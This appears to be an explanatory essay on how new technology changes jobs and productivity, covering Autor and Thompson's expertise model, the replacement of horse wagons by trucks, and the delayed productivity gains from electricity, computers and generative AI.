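Suppose φ is 0.6 and θ is 1.5, the value that Autor and Thompson use in their illustrations. The job then has 0.6 of expert tasks and 0.6 of generic ones. When I is 0.3, machines do a quarter of the work. When I is just under 0.6, they do nearly half. The worker still needs the same skill as at the start but produces more, so pay keeps rising, provided the machines are productive enough. When I reaches 0.6, machines take over the last expert task. Anyone can do the remaining tasks, so pay immediately drops to the level of unskilled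 jobs and employment jumps as new people enter the occupation.

The same thing can happen with a job of four tasks. Imagine a town where ten bookkeeping clerks each serve ten clients at $80 a week per client, so each clerk earns $800 a week. A clerk spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks, from easiest to hardest: sorting receipts, entering figures, matching the books to the bank statement, and tracing errors. Seventy people in town can do the first two tasks, but only the ten clerks can do all four. Anyone who can do the first two could earn $500 a week elsewhere. Suppose also that demand has a price elasticity of 2, so that halving the fee brings four times as many clients.

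A free program that does any two of the tasks lets each clerk serve twenty clients. What happens next depends on which two.

| | People able to do the job | Clerks employed | Weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program | 10 | 10 | $800 |
| Program does the two easy tasks | 10 | 10 | $1,131 |
| The same, but three clerks cannot keep up | 7 | 7 | $1,352 |
| Program does the two hard tasks | 70 | 51 | $500 |

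If the program takes the easy tasks, ten clerks can serve 200 clients. The fee has to fall to about $57 to attract that many, but each clerk now collects it from twenty clients, and the clerks keep the gain because nobody else can enter the trade. If the program takes the hard tasks, dozens of people can do the remaining work, and they enter the trade until it pays no better than their alternative. The fee falls to $25, the town buys ten times as much bookkeeping, and the original clerks lose $300 a week.

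The table also shows a gap in the model. Removing the easy tasks does not by itself cut employment, because the hardest task was always part of the job and the same ten people qualify. In Autor and Thompson's equations, too, employment in such an occupation stays constant and falls only relative to occupations that have become easier to enter. It falls outright only if something else changes, as in the third row, where three clerks could cope when tracing errors took a quarter of the week but not when it took half. Autor and Thompson have something like this in mind when they write that fewer people qualify for a job after its simple tasks have gone.

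### Measuring expertise with rare words

To test this, Autor and Thompson needed to know how much expertise each task required and which tasks had disappeared. They took task descriptions from two US Labor Department catalogues of occupations, one from 1977 and the other, called O*NET, from 2018.

Autor and Thompson measured expertise by the vocabulary used to describe tasks. Specialists invent words for things they discuss often and other people rarely do, such as the economist's "elasticity". A task is therefore probably an expert one if describing it requires rare words from a predictable field. "Pernicious" is rare but doesn't count as a specialist's word because it appears in novels, law and medicine alike. Autor and Thompson scored each word with an index that educators had compiled from 60,000 samples of text, in which ten points mean a tenfold difference in frequency. "Color" scores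 61.0 and "luminance" 30.5, so "luminance" is roughly a thousand times rarer. They reversed the scale so that a higher score meant more expertise, then averaged the words in each task and the tasks in each occupation. Because everyday words like "mop" can also be rare in print, they adjusted the scores with a list of 3,000 words that nine- and ten-year-olds know.

The two catalogues seldom describe a task in the same words, so Autor and Thompson used a language model to convert each description into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar lists for descriptions that have similar meanings. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. They set the cutoff for a close match after checking 600 matches by hand.

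File clerks, for example, lost about 13 per cent of their tasks, including operating a keypunch, a machine for punching data into cards. These tasks required much less expertise than the job did on average, so losing them raised the average by 0.23 standard deviations. But the clerks also took on some very simple data entry, which lowered the average by 0.28, so overall the job required slightly less expertise.

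### What they found

Across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, pay rose where the remaining tasks became more expert, and employment fell. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks had higher pay and more workers. These are the average relationships, per decade:

| Change in the occupation | Pay | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Average expertise rises by 0.1 standard deviations | +1.8% | −5.1% |
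| Number of tasks rises by 10% | +3.3% | +14% |

Their leading example is two groups of clerks whose pay and employment moved in opposite directions. The dollar figures below are adjusted for inflation. The last row multiplies employment by hourly pay, assuming average hours did not change.

| 1980 to 2018 | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | 1.62m to 1.11m (−32%) | 0.54m to 1.48m (+175%) |
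| Hourly pay | $13.07 to $18.17 (+39%) | $14.30 to $12.43 (−13%) |
| Total pay of the occupation | −5% | +139% |

Average pay for all American workers rose by about a quarter over the same period, so the accounting clerks' 39 per cent rise took them only from roughly 81 per cent of the average to roughly 90. The inventory clerks' loss is larger relative to the average, as their pay fell from 89 per cent of it to about 61.

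A correlation between expertise and pay could arise for many reasons, so Autor and Thompson also looked for a cause. Computers mostly took over routine tasks, which follow fixed rules. Routine tasks made up about half of the tasks in the 1977 catalogue but two thirds of those that later disappeared. They were the hard part of some occupations and the chores in others. Using only the 1977 descriptions, Autor and Thompson worked out how expertise in each occupation would change if every routine task vanished. Relative pay then fell in the occupations predicted to lose expertise and rose in those predicted to gain it. This is better evidence than the correlation because later changes in pay could not have influenced the 1977 catalogue.

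### How far to trust it

The result holds on average but explains little of what happened to any single occupation. On its own, the change in expertise accounts for about 3.5 per cent of the differences between occupations in pay growth and about 2 per cent of those in employment growth. Trade, fashion, regulation and growth in demand account for much of the rest.

The vocabulary measure is rough as well. Dental assistants score 2.11, well above computer scientists at 1.33, but earned less than half as much. Executives score too low because the catalogues describe their work in vague phrases such as "prepare plans". Autor and Thompson also could not separate pay changes among people who stayed in an occupation from the effect of changes in who worked there. If the least skilled accounting clerks left, average pay would have risen even without raises.

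The evidence on employment is the weaker half of the finding. In the test that uses the 1977 catalogue, there is no detectable effect on employment until Autor and Thompson leave out four occupations that collapsed: telephone operators, lathe operators, textile machine operators and miscellaneous office machine operators. They had to exclude typists, mail carriers and bank tellers from the start, because every task in those jobs counted as routine, leaving nothing to score. These exclusions are reasonable for a theory about what happens to the rest of a job when machines take over part of it. But workers worried about their jobs would most want to know about these occupations, and the theory explains little about jobs in which machines do everything.

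Accounting clerks may also have declined simply because demand for bookkeeping was close to saturation. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility, although they assume that demand for an occupation's work is elastic. In the example of the town, a demand elasticity of 0.5 would push the clerks' pay down to $500 and leave work for only nine of them. The pay of actual clerks rose, which favours the expertise explanation, but pay was rising for most people and clerks could have left for better jobs.

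### What to ask about AI

Autor and Thompson suggest that forecasters ask which of a job's tasks AI will take over, and whether those are the expert ones, instead of asking whether AI will automate the job. They point out that proofreading is a chore for a professor but a skilled task for an editorial assistant, so the same program could help the professor and undercut the assistant. Lists of occupations "exposed" to AI count the tasks that AI could do without separating the expert ones from the rest. A government that used such a list to choose whom to retrain could retrain people whose pay was about to rise.

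The law can block the effect. An AI system that diagnoses illness could let nurses do work now reserved for doctors, which would raise nurses' pay and perhaps lower doctors', but only if the rules on who may diagnose change. The direction can also reverse over time. Software first made warehouse work simpler and easier to enter, but Amazon is now trying to replace more than half a million warehouse jobs with robots, and the remaining jobs could become more technical, better paid and scarcer.

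Research described by UNC Kenan-Flagler found that firms that hire people with AI skills reduce their demand for traditional accounting work in tax, audit and financial reporting. Firms that used more AI in accounting filed their annual reports about five days sooner, and a typical one saved roughly $425,000 in audit costs. The researchers expect fewer accountants, with higher productivity for those who stay. In Autor and Thompson's terms, this could help experienced accountants, for whom preparing documents and checking numbers is a chore, and hurt trainees, for whom it is most of the job. Firms that hire for AI skills may differ from others in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that AI caused the fall in demand.

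The model's assumption that machines never take over the generic tasks was reasonable for 1980 to 2018, when a computer could do the ledger but not talk to the client about it. AI agents, which carry out multi-step jobs with little human direction, could in principle do all four of the clerk's tasks in the example and then write to the client. Before applying the result to an occupation, a forecaster has to work out whether any task will be left for a person.

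## Trucks, horses and drivers

Wagon drivers still had work to do after motor trucks replaced horses. The engine took over the pulling, but a person still had to steer, load and deliver. But people usually cite the truck as a warning that firms that refused it went under, and seldom as an example of workers keeping their work.

### How makers sold trucks

Truck makers aimed their advertising at the owners who paid for the horses. In January 1912, the maker of ALCO trucks asked them, "What do Your Horses Cost?", according to The Henry Ford's *American Locomotive Company Advertisement*. In a headline of 21 June 1919, General Motors claimed that one of its trucks, with one driver, would replace four wagons, four drivers and 16 horses, as The Henry Ford's *1919 General Motors Truck Company Advertisement* records.

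The claim that one truck driver could do the work of four wagon drivers appealed to the owner partly because he would no longer have to pay the other three. If this was right, a town with 100 wagon drivers would need only 25 truck drivers to move the same goods, and it would have to send four times as much by road to keep all 100 drivers in work.

Other people gave smaller ratios. In 1909 Commercial Motor's *The Upkeep of Electric Commercial Vehicles* described a year's test by an ice company near New York, which replaced 20 wagons and 60 horses with ten electric trucks. The trucks doubled the amount the company had invested, but the horses had cost about five times as much to run. In *Use of Motor Trucks*, an American newspaper article from the First World War, the president of the Fulton Motor Truck company estimated that 20,000 trucks could do the work of New York's 60,000 teams of horses.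 At these ratios, haulage would have had to double or triple to keep every driver employed.

Truck sellers also pointed to the price of city land. History Nebraska's *Replacing Old Dobbin With a Delivery Truck* reports Charles E. Stone's 1911 calculation that a horse and wagon took up 90 square feet of street and 144 of stable, while a motor wagon of the same capacity needed 60 square feet in either place.

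### What decided the cost

Whether a truck was cheaper than horses depended on the length of the trip, the number of stops, the state of the roads and the price of oats. Commercial Motor, a British motor-trade paper, published verdicts on the question in 1912, 1920 and 1930. At the time, 12 pence (d.) made a shilling (s.) and 20 shillings made a pound (£).

In 1912 Commercial Motor's *Horse v. Motor* declared that the horse's superiority was "past history", even in town haulage. The master-carters, who owned the horse-haulage firms of Lancashire and Yorkshire, had resisted motors because vehicles had to queue at docks and warehouses, and horses were cheaper to keep waiting. A customer could hire a two-horse lorry for 2s. an hour or less, while a steam wagon and trailer had until recently cost more than 3s. an hour to run. But fodder and carters' wages had risen, and motor costs had fallen.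 The article's example was Fairrie and Co., a Liverpool sugar firm that brought 70,000 tons of raw sugar a year from the docks to its mill, one to four miles away. The firm had halved its costs by switching from master-carters to steam lorries, although the lorries still had to queue.

*The Costly Horse*, published in Commercial Motor in December 1920, went further. It argued that a motor could economically replace almost any horse vehicle, even one that travelled only five miles a day. Before the war, motor salesmen had assumed they could not compete on cost where a vehicle made frequent stops or stood for hours at the docks. But a horse eats whether it works or not, and fodder had become very expensive. These are the article's weekly costs in shillings, including the driver's wages.

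| Vehicle and weekly distance | Horses | Fodder, included in the horses' cost | Motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van for half a ton, 70 miles | 122 | 41 | 113 |
| Van for a ton and a half, 70 miles | 190 | 82 | 173 |
| Dray or lorry for five tons, 80 miles | 378 | 205 | 285 |

The motor van compared even better with the horse on a shorter round. At 30 miles a week, or five miles a day, the small van's cost fell to about 97s. because it used less petrol and wore its tyres less, while the horse cost almost as much as before.

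The contributor understated the cost of the horse, because he left out its food for the twelve weeks a year when he assumed it did not work. Adding that food brings the small horse van to about 134s. for each working week. But about 15s. of this was interest and depreciation on the horse, van and harness. An owner who already had these, and could not sell them for much, saved only the other 119s. by switching to a new motor van, which left him about 6s. a week better off. A fall of a tenth in the price of fodder would have eliminated that gain.

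This explains why many owners switched to motor trucks gradually. The editor had noticed in 1912 that carriers with "enormous stables" were letting them run down, buying no new horses and saving the money for motor wagons. Owners could also keep using the wagons they had already paid for. Invention & Technology reports that in 1911 the Knox company brought out a truck that could pull an ordinary wagon once the wagon's front axle was removed, an early form of the tractor-trailer.

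By 1930 horses were slightly cheaper again, at least for one kind of work. Commercial Motor's *The Horse Versus Motor Problem Answered* (1930) compared a two-horse van with a motor van, each covering 100 miles a week in a big city. Excluding costs common to both, the motor van cost 38s. 6d. a week and the horses 35s. Two things had changed since 1920. Food, grooming and other care for a pair of horses now cost 30s. a week, when food alone had cost 82s. in 1920. Tax on the motor van was now about 10s. a week, and without it the motor van would have been cheaper.

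One writer estimated that a motor van could cover 200 miles a week for another 10s. or 12s., and so replace two horse vans. In practice, slow horse traffic held motor vans up. Some owners who had bought motors for their speed gained little speed and went back to horses. A truck was therefore worth more to each firm once other firms had given up their horses.

### The horse trade's defence

In mid-1920s New York, it still cost less to keep a horse-drawn vehicle waiting than a truck. *The Draught Horse*, a 1926 article in New Zealand's *Otago Daily Times*, reported that horses drew 73 of every 100 goods vehicles on the city's West Street. H. N. Taylor, president of the United States Trucking Corporation, said a five-ton motor truck cost 6 cents a minute, while a horse-drawn vehicle with the same load cost less than 2 cents.

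If a truck travels four times as fast as a wagon, a trip that takes the wagon an hour on the road takes the truck 15 minutes. If each also waits an hour for its load, the trip costs $2.40 by wagon and $4.50 by truck, including the wait. The costs become equal, at $10.80, only when the wagon spends eight hours on the road. Taylor's company kept more than 800 horses for short hauls and 150 trucks for long ones.

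Wayne Dinsmore, secretary of the Horse Association of America, conceded in *Horses Still Have Important Place* that trucks were better where the haul was long or the customer wanted quick service, but he thought horses were more economical for other work. By his figures, a team and wagon that could carry five tons cost $1,500, while a truck of the same capacity cost $6,000. The truck lost $1,200 of its value in a year and the team $250, and the $950 difference would pay for running the team for most of four months.

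General Motors' headline compared one truck with four wagons, while Dinsmore compared one truck with one wagon. At Dinsmore's prices, four teams cost $6,000, the same as a truck, so an owner who could keep the truck busy enough to replace all four saved three drivers' wages at no extra outlay. An owner with work for only one wagon paid four times as much for a truck as for a team and saved no wages.

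The Henry Ford's curators note that early motor vehicles also coped worse than horses with poor roads, and that it was not unusual in the 1920s to see a horse delivering milk, ice or produce, especially in smaller towns. The horse trade was still campaigning in 1941, when the Horse and Mule Association of America published *Why Work Horses* (Wilson, 1941), in which a Minnesota farm manager told farmers that what counts is "What You Save!"

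### Electric trucks

Some owners who gave up horses bought electric trucks rather than petrol ones. Gijs Mom and David Kirsch's *Technologies in tension* (2001) studies the contest between horses, electric trucks and petrol trucks in American cities. According to Quartz's *Early 1900s EVs were marketed to women*, Mom and Kirsch describe a 1912 survey of electric utilities' fleets in which horses shared stables with electric and petrol vehicles. "The question was simply which type of vehicle best suited a given task," they write.

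Electric trucks used no power while standing, so they suited the short rounds with many stops that had kept horses in use. The New York department store B. Altman began trying them in 1898 to save the cost of caring for horses, according to The Henry Ford's *1900 Wood Electric Truck*. In London, Harrods started with about a dozen in 1913 and had 60 by 1917, according to Commercial Motor. A promotional text from the 1920s on GreenTransportation.info reports that the American Railway Express Company had 1,444 electric vehicles in 23 cities, and forecasts "the extinction of the horse" in city haulage and strong competition for the petrol truck.

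The forecast was right about horses but wrong about petrol. The United States had about 12,000 electric commercial vehicles in 1915, by which time American makers had built roughly 170,000 trucks of all kinds. Commercial Motor had put the American cost of moving a ton one mile in 1911 at 9d. by horse, 6d. by electric truck and 3d. by petrol truck, partly because a petrol truck could travel up to 100 miles a day. City firms that used electric trucks disputed such figures and reported that theirs were cheaper to maintain. Range probably mattered more as roads improved and firms sent goods further. The advice to give up horses was sound in the long run, but it did not help an owner choose between electric and petrol trucks.

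### Did refusing the truck ruin anyone?

Some firms that kept horses lost work. The master-carters of Liverpool, for example, lost all of Fairrie's sugar contract to steam lorries. But the only business failures the editor of Commercial Motor mentioned in 1912 were those of the first motor hauliers, which had started in 1901 and quickly closed. The costings and trade articles don't include a count of horse hauliers that went bankrupt, or a comparison with similar firms that bought trucks.

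The timing also makes ruin look less sudden than it does in the popular story. Chicago Public Library's *Horses Go Out of Business* gives 46,662 horse-drawn vehicles in the city in 1916, fewer than 2,000 in 1940 and 329 in 1950, with the fastest change in the 1920s. A draught horse could do a full day's work from about age five to twelve. A Chicago haulier who bought young horses in 1916 could therefore have used them for their full working lives and switched to trucks in 1923, near the middle of the change. A haulier who bought new horses in 1923 took a bigger risk, especially if his work was heavy or long-distance.

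### Horses, stables and forges

Trucks began replacing horses in towns before tractors replaced them on farms. The United States had 23.0 million horses in 1910 and 21.5 million in 1920, according to Time. Census figures show that the number on farms stayed near 19.8 million, while the number elsewhere fell from 3.2 million to 1.7 million.

Farm horses declined later, and mainly for a different reason. The Twentieth Century's *1938* (2013), which reprints a yearbook, attributes their fall from a peak of 21.4 million in 1915 to 10.8 million in 1939 chiefly to the tractor. Farms still had 14.9 million horses and mules in 1940, according to The Twentieth Century's *1940* (2013), and USDA's *Horses and Mules* shows that 72 per cent of farms had at least one. The total fell to 7.6 million in 1950 and 2.9 million in 1959.

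Farmers reduced their stock of horses largely by breeding fewer replacements. *Decline of Horses*, a mid-1920s newspaper article, reported that 43 per cent of farm horses were at least ten years old and only 11 per cent were under four. Mares bore about half as many foals in 1924 as in 1918.

Stable hands lost their work because trucks do not need feeding or grooming. Chest of Books' *Population At Least 10 Years Of Age* reproduces a 1900 census table that lists 64,929 hostlers, who looked after horses, and 33,656 livery stable keepers, who hired horses out. The Census Bureau's long-run series has no separate line for either occupation. Their numbers must have fallen steeply as horses disappeared from towns, but the counts do not show where these workers went.

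A continuous count exists for blacksmiths, who shod horses but also made and mended tools. Together with forge workers, they numbered 238,000 in 1910, 209,000 in 1920, 136,000 in 1930 and 99,000 in 1940. Motor vehicles created new tasks. Attendants at filling stations and car parks rose from 18,000 in 1920 to 245,000 in 1940, when there were also 448,000 car mechanics. Most of these jobs came from private cars. Some smiths may have moved into these jobs, as their experience with metal made them better placed to become mechanics than stable hands, who were skilled with animals.

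Farmers who sold oats and hay lost customers. At the British ration of 1920, which gave a working horse 112 pounds of oats a week, the 1.5 million horses that disappeared from American towns between 1910 and 1920 would have eaten about 4 million tons of oats a year. Breeders suffered too, as the average farm value of a horse fell from about $106 in 1910–14 to $84 in 1939. The census counted fodder growers as farmers, and a farmer could plant something else, so their losses are hard to separate from the other troubles of farming between the wars.

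### What happened to the drivers

A wagon driver's job included more than driving. In Digital History's *A Teamster*, a man who worked for a grocer describes getting up between five and six to look after the horses, taking the wagon out soon after seven, and often finishing at nine or ten at night. One horse sulked when anyone else drove it. Drivers who switched to trucks no longer had to care for horses or benefited from knowing them, but they had an engine to look after. The streets, customers and loading stayed much the same.

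The table gives the main counts from U.S. Census Bureau's *Major Occupation Group of the Experienced Civilian Labor Force*, in thousands.

| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teamsters (wagon drivers) | 441 | 412 | 120 | 31 |
| Drivers of trucks, tractors, buses and taxis, and chauffeurs | 46 | 285 | 972 | 1,515 |
| Deliverymen | 230 | 170 | 187 | 294 |
| Total | 717 | 867 | 1,279 | 1,840 |

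The total grew by 157 per cent in thirty years, while the whole labour force grew by 39 per cent. The categories are loose, and the motor drivers include people who carried passengers. Truck and tractor drivers made up about 79 per cent of the group in 1950, when the bureau counted them separately, which suggests there were about 1.2 million in 1940. The series does not list draymen, who drove heavy carts, separately. The 1900 census had put 538,933 draymen, cab drivers and teamsters in one group, almost exactly the number that the later series divides between teamsters and deliverymen.

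The U.S. Census Bureau warns in *Comparative Occupation Statistics, 1870-1930* that many of its early counts show general trends rather than exact changes. The bureau also changed its definition, from "gainful workers" in the censuses up to 1930 to the "labor force" in 1940, as its *Comparative Occupation and Industry Statistics, 1930 and 1940* explains. Neither problem is large enough to explain a fall from 441,000 teamsters to 31,000.

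Between 1910 and 1920 registered trucks rose from about 10,000 to more than 1.1 million, yet the number of teamsters fell by only 7 per cent, before falling by 71 per cent in the 1920s. The 1920 census counted only 285,000 paid motor drivers of all kinds, about one for every four trucks. Most trucks must have belonged to people such as farmers and shopkeepers, who drove them as part of another job. Typing also became part of other jobs once office staff had word processors, but the demand for full-time drivers kept growing.

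We don't know how many wagon drivers became truck drivers, because the census did not follow individuals. The drivers' union, the Teamsters, tried to help them switch. According to the Teamsters' *Transcontinental Delivery*, the union's president, Dan Tobin, organised truck drivers and pressed horse-and-wagon companies to train their men to drive motor vehicles. Teamsters (2019) records that American Express was among the employers whose drivers learned to drive and repair trucks in 1913. This is the union's own account, but it could be broadly true. In the 1920s the number of teamsters fell by 292,000 and the number of motor drivers rose by 687,000, so there were enough new driving jobs for every teamster who left, although newcomers could have taken many of them.

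The British costing of 1920 suggests that the skill of driving a truck was not very scarce. It allowed 60s. a week for a motor driver and 55s. for the driver of a one-horse van. For the larger van, the figures were 70s. and 65s. The driver of a five-ton lorry and the driver of a five-ton dray both got £4. Learning to drive a truck probably kept a man in work without making him much better off.

Some of the people who worked beside the driver did worse. On London's door-to-door rounds, a horse van needed a boy as well as a driver, while a motor van needed only a driver. Trucks could also power tools. By about 1910 Mack was selling a truck that dug holes for telephone poles and set the poles. In Philadelphia, a crew of two using this truck replaced 18 labourers and two foremen.

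Driving jobs increased because firms sent far more goods by road. If a truck driver did the work of two wagon drivers, as at the ice company, the 1.2 million truck drivers of 1940 could move more than five times as much as the teamsters of 1910. At General Motors' ratio of four, they could move about eleven times as much. These are rough guesses at capacity, since nobody in 1910 measured how much wagons carried.

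Cheaper haulage can explain part of this growth. Suppose one five-ton lorry replaced four drays and covered 320 miles a week. On British figures for 1920, the drays cost 1,513s. a week and the lorry 577s., so the cost of haulage would fall by about 62 per cent. Keeping all four drivers in work would then require a price elasticity of demand of about 1.4. If the lorry replaced only two drays, the cost would halve and an elasticity of about 1 would be enough.

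Trucks also did work that wagons could not. A wholesaler's range typically grew from about 10 miles to as much as 50. Scientific American's *The Versatile Motor Truck* (1911) describes a New York store whose motor wagon covered a route of more than 60 miles every day, and an express company that ran its petrol trucks 20 hours a day with two shifts of drivers. New roads and a larger economy also added freight, and trucks took some from the railways, so lower prices do not explain all the new driving jobs.

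Trucks took about forty years to replace horses, and they did so on long and heavy hauls well before milk rounds. The horses' only task was pulling, which engines took over. Driving survived as a job because every additional truck needed a driver, which would not be true of driverless trucks.

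## Why the gains from a new tool take years to appear

Within weeks of buying a truck, a haulier could compare its running costs with the price of horse feed. Firms that bought computers in the 1970s and 1980s found the savings much harder to see, as did economists who looked for them in national figures.

### The productivity paradox

Economists usually look for such savings in labour productivity, the value of what people produce divided by the hours they work. American labour productivity grew by about 3.3 per cent a year between 1949 and 1973, but only 1.2 per cent a year between 1973 and 1990, when computers were spreading through offices. The economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review* of 12 July 1987 that you could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this puzzle the productivity paradox.

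Computers' share of American investment in business equipment rose from almost nothing in 1975 to more than 27 per cent in 1996, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. Yet computers added only 0.2 percentage points a year to the growth of business output between 1987 and 1993, according to a study cited in Newport's *Beware of Productivity Paradoxes*.

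*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews several possible explanations for why the gains from computers were slow to appear, including that computers made up too small a part of the economy's capital to raise average productivity much. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019), computers reached about 5 per cent of the stock of business equipment only in the late 1980s, up from half that level ten years earlier.

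Growth in output per hour picked up to 2.8 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, and Solow told an interviewer that computers now showed up in the statistics. Growth then fell to 1.3 per cent a year between 2005 and 2016. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at the faster rate and in 54 years at the slower one.

The economist Robert Gordon regards the fast decade as a one-off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that growth in one decade is almost useless for predicting growth in the next. In American data since 1948, labour productivity growth over ten years explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in growth over the following ten. This weakens the pessimists' case for extending a slow decade into the future, but it is not evidence that the next decade will be fast.

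### Electric motors

The economic historian Paul David thought the computer was repeating the history of the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity. In *Computer and Dynamo*, he argued that economists puzzled by computers should study how factories had adopted electric power.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories distributed power before electricity. In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts.

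Factories began using electric motors in about 1883, and most owners put a motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms and another drove 500, through the same shafts and belts as before. The mill got its power from a dam upriver, but the weavers' work hardly changed. Later, engineers divided machines into groups, each with a motor and a short shaft.

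The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved through the plant without doubling back. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, so they could be lighter and have a single storey. A manager could also rearrange one department without shutting down the rest.

Few owners did this quickly. At least half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919. According to David and Wright (1999) in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, the main reason was that the old plants still worked and replacing them did not pay. Electricity also did not become much cheaper until after about 1914. Devine's figures for American manufacturing, with 1879 as 100, show how long the gains took.

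| Year | Hours worked | Output | Output per hour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 184 | 270 | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 256 | 426 | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 320 | 598 | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 305 | 980 | 322 | 75 |

Factory output per hour of work rose by 12 per cent in the 1910s and by 72 per cent in the 1920s. Output per unit of capital, which had been falling for forty years before 1919, also began to rise. Factories made 64 per cent more goods in 1929 than in 1919 with 5 per cent fewer hours of work, because sales grew slightly less than output per hour.

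David and Wright attribute the faster productivity growth in factories to expensive labour as well as electricity. More than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States before 1914, until war and then new laws stopped them. Factory wages, relative to general prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. They argue that this pushed firms to choose workers more carefully and keep them longer, which suited electrified plants, where one unreliable person could disrupt production. Because productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, they look for causes that affected nearly all factories at once, as cheap power and expensive labour both did.

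### The J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains this delay for general purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and lead to other inventions, as steam and electricity did. To benefit from one, a firm has to reorganise its work, retrain its staff and develop new methods. Firms pay for these changes up front, but official statistics mostly leave out the asset they are building. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, in the shape of a J.

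Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each of whom makes goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the business around a new tool. In the third year the ten return to production, and each of the 100 workers makes 10 per cent more than before. The last column counts the redesign as output, valued at the production lost.

| Year | Workers making goods | Goods produced | Goods per worker | Goods and redesign per worker |
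|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | $10m | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | $9m | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 90 | $9m | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 100 | $11m | $110,000 | $110,000 |

A statistician who counts only goods sees the firm's productivity fall by 10 per cent, then jump by 22 per cent. But the firm was no less productive in the first two years, and became 10 per cent more productive in the third. The fall costs the firm $2 million, which it earns back by the end of year 4.

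The later figures can also overstate the firm's gains in efficiency. Economists often measure total factor productivity, which is output compared with labour and capital together. If the redesign isn't counted as capital, the extra $1 million a year seems to come entirely from greater efficiency, when part of it is the return on $2 million of earlier investment.

There is some evidence that firms wait years for the gains from a new tool. A study by Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found small benefits one year after firms invested in information technology and much larger ones over longer periods, with a peak after about seven years. Firms that install large planning systems usually spend several times more on redesign and training than on the hardware and software. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites American census data on early users of industrial AI, in which production was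 disrupted in the short run but most firms improved later.

For the whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017, mostly because of software. They infer the hidden investment from share prices, treating much of a firm's market value beyond its measured assets as assets that accountants missed. But investors also pay more for firms that can overcharge their customers, and they are sometimes too optimistic, so the true adjustment could be much smaller.

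### How quickly people took up each tool

Generative AI has spread faster than computers or the internet did. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55 per cent of Americans and 37 per cent of workers used it in August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT appeared. A tracker by Alex Bick and colleagues, cited in The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, put the share of workers using it at 41 per cent that November, up from 31 per cent a year earlier. The computer figures come from The New York Review of Books, and the internet figure from an earlier paper by Bick's group.

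| Technology in the United States | Starting point | How far it had spread |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | First used in a factory, about 1883 | Just over half of factory power in 1919, about 78 per cent in 1929 |
| Computers at work | First mass-market personal computers, 1977 | A quarter of workers in 1987, half by the later 1990s |
| Internet | Opened fully to business, 1995 | About 20 per cent of adults after two years |
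| Generative AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 41 per cent of workers after three years |

The rows measure different things, so they give only a rough ranking. The electricity row shows its share of the power that drove machines, which required someone to buy and install a motor. The generative AI row includes workers who ask a chatbot a question only now and then. Chatbots also spread quickly because they run on phones, computers and networks that people had spent decades buying, whereas a factory owner in 1890 often had to buy a generator as well as a motor.

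Widespread use can add little to output if people use the tool for a small part of their work. The Nightly suggests looking at three numbers: how many people use AI, how much they use it, and how much it improves each task. Multiplying them gives a rough estimate of the gain:

gain in output per hour = share of workers × share of their hours × improvement in those hours

Suppose 41 per cent of workers use AI for a tenth of their hours and get 15 per cent more done in that time. The one-time gain for the whole workforce is 0.41 × 0.1 × 0.15, or about 0.6 per cent. If every worker used AI for half their hours, the gain would be 7.5 per cent, but reaching that point would probably mean reorganising jobs, which takes longer than getting access to the tool.

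Actual use may be lighter than the example assumes. *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？* (高, 2026), an article by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. They used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it at all. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, yet more than 80 per cent of executives said it had no measurable effect on employment or productivity in the past three years.

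Even a change that people expect can take decades. In 1999, people already expected the internet to transform shops, but online sales were 0.2 per cent of American retail sales, and they approached 10 per cent only two decades later. Online sellers had to build a distribution network, and customers had to get used to buying from a screen. Over those two decades, warehouse stores and supercentres changed retail more than the internet did.

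Many workers can lose their jobs even while productivity grows slowly, however. In 2016 the United States had 3.5 million drivers of trucks, taxis, buses and similar vehicles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated what would happen if self-driving vehicles let 1.5 million people do the same work. Two million drivers could lose their jobs, but the number of workers private employers need would fall only from 122 million to 120 million. Productivity would rise by 1.7 per cent, or 0.17 percentage points a year over ten years.

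### What studies of AI have measured

The best-known gain is in customer support, where Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 staff whose firm brought in an AI assistant that suggested replies. Those with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. The least experienced gained most, as *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) also notes, while the most experienced gained little. At the average rate, 87 people could do the work of 100, so the firm would need about 15 per cent more customer problems to keep everyone busy.

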